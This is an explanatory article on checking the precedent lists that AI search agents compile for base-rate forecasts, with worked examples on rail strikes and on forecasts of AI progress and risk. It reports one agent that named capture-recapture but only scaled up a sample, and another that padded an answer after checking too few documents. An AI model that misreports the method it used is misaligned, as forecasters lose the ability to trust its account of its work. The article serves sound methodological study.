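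The agent may also have recorded some long strikes as short. The first sample included 52 of the 344 entries recorded as short, and none was long. Up to 17 of the 344 could still be long, which would raise the base rate to about 9%. She checks another 48 and again finds no long ones, which lowers the limit from 17 to eight.

| Agent's record | Entries | Checked | Really long | Really short | Don't belong |
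|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two weeks | 56 | 56 | 16 | 34 | 6 |
| Two weeks or less | 344 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 10 |

About 360 of the 400 entries belong on the list. The 16 confirmed long strikes give a base rate of 4.4%, and eight hidden ones would raise it to 6.7%. Dividing the 16 long strikes by the 140 genuine strikes she checked would overstate the rate at 11%, because she checked every supposedly long strike but fewer than a third of the others.

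An agent can also infer too much from a small sample. In the MExAS archive of contradictions, Claude Opus 5.5's sub-agents marked 5,161 documents as "uncertain". Zhang and colleagues report that Opus looked at 30 of them and then added all 5,161 to its answer, which had a precision of 54.9%. A sample of 30 can estimate what share of the uncertain documents belong in the answer, to within about 18 percentage points at worst, but it can't identify which ones.

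The reported precision and recall imply that the answer included about 7,600 wrong documents. The sub-agents must have marked at least 2,400 of these as definite contradictions, so checking only the uncertain documents would have missed them.

### Seeding with known cases

None of these checks shows how many strikes are missing. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that checking returned items can't set any useful limit on the number missed. Checking them gives the same results whether all of the omitted items are relevant or none are, so the forecaster has to look outside the list to estimate how many are missing.

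One way to spot-check a list of precedents, called seeding, is to collect some known cases from a separate source and count how many of them the agent found. *LOCATE*, an evaluation of search methods for medical reviews, similarly calculated the share of studies in a reference set that each search missed.

The forecaster takes her seeds from union archives and from registers that transport ministries compiled before anyone knew how long the strikes would last. She chooses 10 long strikes and 40 short ones, because a random sample of 50 would include very few long ones. The agent's list includes nine of the long strikes (90%) but only 24 of the short ones (60%).

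Dividing the 16 confirmed long strikes by their recall of 0.9 gives about 18, and dividing the other 344 strikes by their recall of 0.6 gives about 573. This raises the estimated number of strikes from 360 to about 590 and lowers the base rate from 4.4% to 3.0%. With only 40 short seeds, the true recall for short strikes could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.74, which alone would put the base rate between 2.3% and 3.7%.

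Seeds only show how well the agent finds similar cases. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) makes this point about tests that look for known names in web archives. If the forecaster took her seeds from an encyclopedia, they would mostly be famous strikes, and the agent's recall would look too high. She should also keep the seeds out of the agent's instructions.

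### Sampling the rejected candidates

An agent may come across a relevant case and wrongly reject it. Lawyers sorting large collections of documents for a lawsuit check for this kind of error with an elusion test, in which they take a random sample of the documents they rejected and count how many are relevant. According to *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, a guide from ACEDS, an association of specialists in this work, the test is supplementing or even replacing older validation methods.

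Suppose the rail agent kept a log of 1,000 rejected candidates. The forecaster checks 100 of them and finds three that meet her rule, so about 30 of the 1,000 probably do, with a plausible range of about 10 to 85. The estimate from the seeds was about 230 missing strikes, so most of those were probably never among the agent's candidates, and she would gain more from new searches than from rereading the log.

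Finding nothing relevant in a sample of rejected sentences is less reassuring when the search rejected many. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which a search rejects 70,000 of 100,000 sentences. If a random sample of 300 rejected sentences contains nothing relevant, there could still be up to 853 relevant sentences among the 70,000, at 97.5% confidence. One relevant sentence in the sample would raise that limit to 1,287, and two would raise it to 1,668.

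To calculate recall, she needs to know how many relevant items the search found as well as how many it missed. In the same example, 100 of 500 sentences sampled from the 30,000 that the search selected are relevant. Together, the two samples show that recall is at least 85%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* also recommends sampling both accepted and rejected documents, because an elusion test alone can make recall look too high.

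A small margin of error for the rejected pile can also leave a large one for recall. Lawyers often used samples of 2,399 documents, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces to a formula for a margin of two percentage points. Suppose a search has found 5,000 relevant documents and rejected 70,000. Recall is 88% if 1% of the rejected documents are relevant, but 78% if 2% are. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that sellers and commentators have greatly exaggerated how accurately such samples measure recall.

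If the checker sometimes overlooks relevant items, the limit has to rise. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide it by the lowest plausible share of relevant items that the checker recognizes. If that share is 80%, a limit of 853 becomes about 1,070. They also insist on fixing the search and the sampling plan before looking at the results. If the forecaster uses the missed strikes to improve her search, she needs a fresh sample to test the new version.

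### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching some animals, marking them, and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. The same method, capture-recapture, works with two searches. If the first finds $n_1$ cases, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ cases appear in both, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose a second search finds 300 genuine rail strikes, 240 of which are among the 360 on the first list. The first search then seems to have found 80% of all strikes (240 of 300). That gives a total of 450, much lower than the 590 estimated from the seeds.

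The likely reason is that both searches find the famous strikes. For example, a class of 100 cases might have 40 famous ones and 60 obscure ones. If each search has a 90% chance of finding each famous case and a 20% chance of finding each obscure one, it will find 48 cases on average. The two searches will share about 35 cases, so the formula will give a total of only 66. Since the two lists together have about 61 different cases, the forecaster would conclude that she was missing about five when she was missing 39.

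If she could apply the formula to each group separately, the average figures would give the right totals of 40 and 60. But the two searches share only about two of the obscure cases, and one more or one fewer would change the estimate for that group a lot.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a study of deaths in the Gaza conflict, lists the method's assumptions: the population stays the same between the two searches, every case is equally easy to find, the searches are independent, and nobody makes mistakes when matching cases across lists. Violations can also make the estimate too high, because $m$ will be too small if the two searches use different languages and tend to find different strikes, or if the forecaster doesn't notice that two names refer to the same strike.

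False entries also inflate the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of citations within a computer-checked proof, shows that comparing a perfect list with an imperfect one overestimates the total by a factor of 1 divided by the imperfect list's precision (the share of its entries that are genuine). If the forecaster had used all 400 entries instead of the 360 genuine ones, the estimate would have been 500 instead of 450.

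More complicated versions use more than two lists or allow for differences between cases, but then the answer depends on the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* reports that Rücker and colleagues applied such methods to two medical reviews. Depending on the model, the estimated number of missing articles was 82 or 127 for the first review and 140 or 188 for the second.

*Coverage-Aware Web Crawling for Domain-Specific Supplier Discovery via a Web--Knowledge--Web Pipeline* (2026) uses overlap between sources to decide when to stop looking for companies. Its estimator, Chao1, adds $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the number of cases found, where $f_1$ is the number that appear in exactly one source and $f_2$ the number in exactly two. In the example with 100 cases, Chao1 would estimate about 71. An estimate from overlap is therefore best treated as a minimum when both searches favor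 famous cases.

If an agent reports a capture-recapture estimate, the forecaster should check the calculation. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), which tests AI research agents, describes one that was told to use this method. The agent named the method but only scaled up a small sample, and never used the data it had downloaded for measuring overlap.

### Correcting the base rate

The forecaster corrected her base rate by checking all the supposedly long strikes. On a much longer list, that may be too much work. If she knows how accurately the agent codes outcomes, she can instead solve the miscoding formula for the true share:

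$$\rho = \frac{\rho^* + \beta - 1}{\alpha + \beta - 1}$$

Here $\rho^*$ is the observed share, $\alpha$ is the fraction of long strikes that the agent codes correctly, and $\beta$ is the fraction of short strikes it codes correctly. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 90%, an observed share of 14% becomes (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 5%.

The result is very sensitive to $\beta$ when the outcome is rare. The corrected share is 1.3% if the agent codes 87% of short strikes correctly, and 8.4% if it codes 93% correctly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the coder is not much better than chance.

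*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On a labeled set, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If it had then called 5% of the pairs in a large collection similar, the corrected share would be 2.1%, but it would be zero if the model's true accuracy on dissimilar pairs were 95% instead of 97%. The paper therefore repeats the calculation 10,000 times with slightly different accuracy rates and samples of papers, and reports the range of results.

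The accuracy rates also have to come from similar cases. The forecaster's random sample of 60 contained perhaps three long strikes, far too few to estimate $\alpha$. She could measure the agent's accuracy in a country with complete official records, but the agent may be less accurate elsewhere. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) raises the same problem and notes that a larger labeled sample would not solve it. In its example, the corrected difference between two versions of a prompt could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points.

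Prediction-powered inference avoids the assumption about accuracy by using a random sample from the list itself. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives one version:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

The first term is the true share in the checked sample. The second adjusts that share if the agent recorded the outcome at a different rate in the sample than among the unchecked cases. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the agent's records follow the true outcomes.

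Suppose the forecaster checks a random 100 of the 400 entries and, for simplicity, all of them belong on the list. She finds that seven of the strikes were long, but the agent had recorded 17 of the 100 as long. It had recorded 39 of the other 300 (13%) as long, so her sample probably has too many long strikes. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, the estimated share of long strikes is 7% + 0.25 × (13% − 17%) = 6%. If the agent's records were useless, $\lambda$ would be close to zero and she would rely on her own 100 checks.

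Both corrections apply only to the strikes on the list. Neither can adjust for the short strikes that the agent failed to find.

### Models and people as checkers

A language model could check all 400 entries, but its accuracy depends on how the task is worded. When Bosse and colleagues had o3 look for mistakes in the work of search agents, it did much better when asked separately about each kind of mistake at each step than when asked to list the problems in the whole record. Open-ended requests produced many false alarms and caught only a small fraction of the real failures. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran similarly found that a model shown a whole list at once tended to accept it if most of the items looked plausible.

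The forecaster should therefore ask the model about one strike at a time, for example whether a given article states that the strike began on 3 May and ended on 20 May. Models can be quite good at answering such questions. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash judged whether sources supported the claims in AI search answers. It agreed with one human annotator on 90% of claims and with another on 95%. The two annotators had agreed with each other on 88% of an earlier set.

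Finer distinctions are harder to judge. The legal checker in *GANDR* (2026) chose one of four verdicts for each claim and matched the verdict of two law-trained annotators only 46% of the time. It often agreed with them that a claim lacked support but disagreed about what was wrong with it. For a list of precedents, a few yes-or-no questions will probably work better than one question with several possible answers.

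A checker that reports few errors may be missing others. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defects in customer service conversations. If such a checker flagged 10% of cases, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%, though the paper gives this range only as a rough illustration.

The forecaster can measure a checker's recall by planting errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems check them. The first set of errors was too easy, so he made them subtler. GPT-5.5 then caught 71, the most of any system, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model again found no more errors, so a different model is a better choice for a second opinion.

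In all seven errors that no system caught, Litvak had deleted information. A model reviewing a finished list may likewise overlook a missing strike, which is another reason to use seeds. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch those 71 errors.

A failed check doesn't prove that a precedent is false. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a strict checker that used no language model and confirmed only about a quarter of the numerical claims. It was right on 78 of the 85 claims it confirmed, but people could trace more than half of the claims it didn't confirm. A language model confirmed more of the traceable claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. If the forecaster deleted every strike that a checker couldn't confirm, she would probably lose many obscure ones, so she should look into the unconfirmed strikes herself.

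People asked to check references may not do it. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 authors copied references into their papers without checking them, and 77% of 30 peer reviewers didn't check references thoroughly. It may help to have each checker copy out the sentence that gives the strike's dates, because they have to open the source to find it.

### A short checklist

The checks below start with those that could change the forecast most when the base rate is a share and the outcome is rare. If the base rate is a count of events per year, seeding should come first, because it raised the estimated number of strikes by almost two thirds.

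1. Write down the inclusion rule, then check every case recorded as having the rare outcome. This lowered the base rate from 14% to about 4%.
2. Check at least 100 random cases recorded as not having it. After 52 clean checks, the base rate could still have been 9%.
3. Seed the search with known cases of both kinds, including obscure ones. This lowered the base rate from 4.4% to 3.0%.
4. Sample the rejected candidates and run a second, different search. Add the cases they turn up and treat any estimate from overlap as a minimum.
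5. Estimate how many entries don't belong. Here they made up 10% of the list but hardly changed the share, because the agent had recorded them as long about as often as the genuine strikes.

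## Forecasts of AI progress and risk built on precedents

The forecaster studying rail strikes had archives to check her list against. Forecasts about AI often rest on precedents that are fewer and harder to define. To judge whether AI might improve very suddenly, people look at earlier jumps in technology. To estimate when it might match human abilities, they look at how long other ambitious research took. Risk assessments start from how often attacks or accidents have happened so far. In two well-known examples, people compiled the lists of precedents because language models could not yet do this kind of research.

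### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looks for technologies that at some point improved far faster than their own history suggested. It measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a figure had been rising by two units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. A jump of at least 100 years counted as large, and a researcher judged it robust if it clearly broke with an established trend.

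The trends in AI Impacts' investigation of discontinuous progress were not a random sample. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected about ninety suggestions through Facebook, Quora, a public bounty and image searches for graphs with abrupt changes. It favored trends that seemed likely to contain a jump and had easily found data. The group left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

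AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years' progress. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. Twelve of the trends (32%) had at least one large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound because of how it chose the trends. Neither of the two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had a discontinuity of ten years or more.

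*A prior for technological discontinuities* draws on a separate list, in which 12 of 50 technologies had a big discontinuity. If a third of those 12 met AI Impacts' stricter standard, the rate would be 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' figure. AI Impacts counted trends rather than technologies, which may explain part of the gap.

Researchers may also classify some precedents differently depending on which growth curve they use. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in warship size. But warships had grown along a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that.

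In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) writes that she had once thought discontinuous jumps in progress were rarer because good examples were hard to find. Her group later found many jumps in places where it hadn't been looking for them, and she concluded that its deliberate searches hadn't been very effective. A forecaster could make the same mistake by treating a search agent's short list as evidence that few examples exist.

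### How long ambitious research takes

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated when researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored how close AGI seemed. His basic model uses only how hard comparable projects have been and how many years AI researchers had tried without success.

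The model treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Suppose that before the field began, a reasonable person would have given its first year a chance of 1 in $N$. After $n$ years of failure, the chance for the next year is

$$E(p) = \frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

The number $v$ sets how firmly the person held the original estimate. Davidson mostly uses $v = 1$, and in that case the chance of success within the next $m$ years works out to

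$$\frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

In "Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines", Tom Davidson estimated the chance of AGI from the number of years AI research had gone without producing it. He counted from 1956, which gave 64 failed years by the end of 2020, and chose a first-year chance of success of about 1 in 300. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was therefore 16/379, or about 4%. Laplace's rule of succession gives 20%, but it implies that AI's founders had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year.

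Nearly everything depends on $N$, and Davidson chose it with the help of four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggested | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field tried to build | Above 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 or 1/300 | Weakly informative |
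| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The conjectures had the best data but the least resemblance to AGI. Davidson assumed there had been two transformative developments, and he acknowledged that possibly none had been comparable to AGI. The first class contained 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years. All 11 came from successful fields, and he tried to allow for this selection bias in his estimate of 1/300.

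His formula shows how much that bias could matter. If half of all such efforts succeed within 75 years, as the 11 examples suggest, $N$ is 76 and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 10%. If the list left out another 11 efforts that never succeeded, only a quarter succeed within 75 years, $N$ is 226, and the chance is 5%. If it instead left out 11 efforts that succeeded so quickly that nobody remembers them as ambitious, three quarters succeed within 75 years, $N$ is 26, and the chance is 15%.

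A single miscopied figure can have as large an effect. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a clear guide to Davidson's model, gives his best guess for the first-year chance of AGI as 4%. That was his result for the chance of AGI by 2036, while his first-year chance was about 0.3%. Someone who put 4% into the formula as the first-year chance would get a 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

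Davidson's final estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1 to 18%. It combined the yearly model with versions that count growth in researchers and computing power, and it gave some weight to AGI being impossible. These numbers reflect what he chose to consider in 2021 and are of little use as a current forecast, mainly because, as he noted, the model leaves out evidence about how capable AI already is.

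### More recent forecasts

Davidson's recent work concerns how AI progress might unfold. According to the title of a 2026 article listed on his Forethought page, data bottlenecks will slow an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) but won't prevent it.

Other forecasters extrapolate from measurements of AI itself. The AI Futures Project has used the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR that rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and another's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) shortened the timelines slightly again.

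Human forecasts can underestimate the pace of AI progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher reports that predictions they had made in January for the year's progress in software engineering looked "much too conservative" within two months. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed widely, and their differences accounted for about half the variation in the forecasts.

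### Risk estimates from simulated experts

Language models now supply some of the numbers in risk assessments. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models of cyberattacks, such as ransomware against a small company. Each combines the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage per attack. The starting values come from historical rates and case studies from the security press, government agencies and security vendors. Language models simulating experts then estimated how much AI would change each value.

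Murray and colleagues are unusually open about their checks. A specialist reviewed each set of starting values, and one expert checked all the models' estimates for implausible values. For one scenario, nine human experts also made their own estimates. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but often gave lower estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers or attempts. Their estimate of total risk was also lower, and they were less uncertain. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

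A review for implausible values will probably catch an extreme value but miss one that is modestly off because of gaps in the underlying records. These modest errors compound because the model multiplies its four factors. If each factor is 20% too low, the estimated harm is 59% too low, even though no single value looks odd.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated experts more thoroughly. In the Delphi method, experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of each other's reasons and then revise. Lorenz and Fritz first checked whether panels of five simulated experts could predict an AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark from other agents' scores. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, predictions correlated with actual scores at 0.91 to 0.98 on three benchmarks. Across all the models tested, the true score fell within the experts' stated ranges in only 39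 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

This tests the models' judgment, but it provides little evidence of how well they find precedents, because the prompt supplied a table of closely related scores. Someone estimating how often ransomware gangs attack hospitals has to find the attacks first.

Interest in using language models as simulated experts is growing nonetheless. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants thought simulated experts could replace or supplement human experts, because people who understand both AI and a particular risk are scarce and expensive. The participants wanted the models to follow a structured process like the one used with human experts.

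Information about how well models forecast AI itself is harder to find. In Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), major models answer most of the site's open questions, and Metaculus has many questions about AI, such as what the highest score on a benchmark will be by a certain date. The Forecasting Research Institute tests models on ForecastBench, but its regular panel on AI progress consists of people. Neither organization appears to publish separate scores for models on questions about AI.

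Some projects on other subjects disclose more. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group that monitors American democracy, gives the reasoning of three AI forecasting systems for each question, so readers can look up any precedent the systems mention. None of the AI forecasts and risk assessments described here appears to report what share of the relevant precedents its search found.

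### One forecast from different lists

Suppose a risk analyst wants to know how likely a new kind of autonomous system is to cause a serious accident in its first year. Companies have introduced 60 comparable systems, and three of them caused such an accident, for a base rate of 5%. Her search agent finds all three, because they made the news, but misses 40 of the systems that caused no trouble. The base rate calculated from its list is three in 20, or 15%.

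The agent can just as easily underestimate the rate. Suppose nine of the 60 systems caused accidents, but the companies concealed the accidents involving six of them. If the agent finds all 60 systems and records those six as uneventful, it will calculate a rate of 5% when the true rate is 15%.

If companies plan to introduce five more such systems and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 23% at a base rate of 5% and 56% at 15%. The analyst can't tell from either list alone which way it is wrong. She needs a register of systems in the first case and a source that the companies don't control in the second.

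### Fast growth and sudden breaks

Forecasts that extrapolate AI trends depend less on lists of precedents, but they still need a kind of base rate for how often fast growth stops. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models did worse on series with accelerating growth that may then break.

Researchers compared up to 30 models released before the middle of 2026, ranking them by an index that combines many benchmarks. In one test, the models received the first 60 steps of a simulated epidemic as plain numbers and predicted up to 210 steps ahead. Infections grew exponentially until a public health measure reversed the trend. Each model forecast five percentiles, from the 10th, the value it gave the outcome a 10% chance of falling below, to the 90th.

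The table shows how capability related to accuracy on the longer forecasts. A negative number means that more capable models did worse.

| Series | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Linear growth with the same kind of crash | +0.61 |
| US house prices from 2006 | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Covid cases | −0.54 |
| US measles, 1928–1962 | −0.41 |
| Modern US influenza | +0.14 (not significant) |

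Capable models did better when growth was linear, so crashes alone didn't cause the problem. On the fast-growing series, they detected the pattern and raised their 90th-percentile forecasts to follow it, but hardly changed their 10th-percentile forecasts. When growth stopped, the 90th-percentile forecasts were far above the outcome.

The scoring rule determines whether an overly high upper percentile affects a model's score. Suppose a series stands at 100 and two models each give a 90% chance that it will be higher next year. One model's 90th percentile is 400, the other's is 4,000, and the outcome is 150. Both models get a Brier score of 0.01 on the yes-or-no question. Pinball loss, which scores a single percentile, is one tenth of the excess when a 90th percentile is above the outcome, so it is 25 for the first model and 385 for the second.

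Merrill and colleagues mainly used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which in effect adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\right)^2 dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the result will be at most $z$, and $y$ is the actual result. If a model gives some probability to absurdly high values, CRPS penalizes it at thousands of thresholds. In forecasts about a computer strategy game, more capable models did better by Brier score on yes-or-no questions (+0.45) but worse by CRPS on matching questions about amounts (−0.42). The reversal also appeared when the researchers calculated both scores from the same forecasts. A Brier score would reveal the problem on questions with thresholds far out in the upper tail, but the usual forecasting benchmarks rarely include such questions.

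The study is partly about model size, but most of it concerns capability, which rises with newer training methods as well as size. Only one comparison, between two sizes of Llama 3.1, isolates size. The larger version did worse on the epidemics, as did the versions trained further to follow instructions.

When asked directly, models correctly identified the hyperinflation crisis in 46 of 48 trials, but naming the subject didn't improve the pattern in their forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize them but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. A model can evidently recall how such episodes end without using that knowledge in its forecasts. Naming the country and date did improve forecasts about Covid, though the models may have remembered what happened.

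Merrill and colleagues chose the Covid, housing and hyperinflation series because the trend in each had broken, so those results can't show how often models fail this way in practice. The measles data avoids that problem by including every usable season. None of these series concerned AI, but *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) describes an AI series with a similar shape. Time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold more recently, and the post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. A capable model's upper percentiles for AI progress could be far too high if growth does slow, but may turn out better than the cautious human forecasts of January if it doesn't.

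### Shared models, recycled lists and self-assessment

Forecasters who ask the same model for precedents will tend to miss the same ones. If ten analysts receive the list of 20 autonomous systems, they will all start from 15%, and their agreement will look like confirmation. There is fairly good evidence that different models share gaps, since large text collections repeat the same facts and models made the same mistakes in forecasting tests. It is not known how many forecasters of AI rely on the same model.

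*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes giving one model several expert profiles, such as different kinds of security specialist, and averaging the answers. The profiles may lead the model to weigh the evidence differently, but they can't add an incident that it never learned about, so all the simulated experts share the same gaps. One would expect such a panel to produce the narrow uncertainty that Murray and colleagues observed, though that could have other causes.

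Model-written text is also becoming a source for later searches. One website's entry for Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors* includes an abstract labeled as AI-generated. The abstract gives the right figures for 2100 but describes the method as partly an "inside view" approach, although Davidson deliberately left out inside-view evidence. Longterm Wiki has a machine-written summary, last updated in January 2026, which states that human professionals hold a significant lead over forecasting bots, but that lead had nearly vanished by the summer tournament.

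These two pages show that such text turns up in searches, but no study appears to have measured whether it has distorted any forecast. A page copied from one model's list of precedents would seem to confirm another model's list. Comparing two searches to check for missing precedents would also fail, because the overlap created by such a page would make an incomplete list look complete.

Models might also understate risks from systems like themselves, though this is more speculative. The lower risk estimates from the simulated experts in the cyberattack study are consistent with this, but also with many other explanations. In a ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz traced a consistent gap between models and people to an ambiguous question, and the gap largely went away when they clarified the wording and asked again. A direct test would compare models' estimates for the same attack carried out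 with an AI system's help and with equally capable human help.

### Wider searches and events without precedent

The human-made lists also had many gaps. AI Impacts never reviewed about fifty of the suggestions it collected. Davidson spent most of his effort on the framework and considered all his arguments about the first-year chance fairly weak, partly because he lacked good data. A search agent could look for failed research programs in a dozen languages, or review all fifty suggestions, for less than a researcher earns in a week. Even an agent that misses a third of the cases might find more than a small team could in a few months. This is a strong argument for using models, but nobody appears to have compared lists that people and models compiled for the same AI forecast.

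For events that have never happened, a longer list helps less. If no technology in a class has caused a global catastrophe, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 in $n + 2$ for the next one. That is 4.5% with 20 precedents and 1.6% with 60, but both figures depend on the rule's assumption that the first case had a 50% chance. Davidson's forecast shows how much such assumptions matter. He drew both a most optimistic estimate of 1 in 50 and a lowest bound of 1 in 3,000 for the first-year chance from the same reference class. Using the lower value instead of the higher one reduces the probability of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 0.5%. Both calculations use the same historical cases, so a person or model searching for precedents would need other evidence to choose between them.
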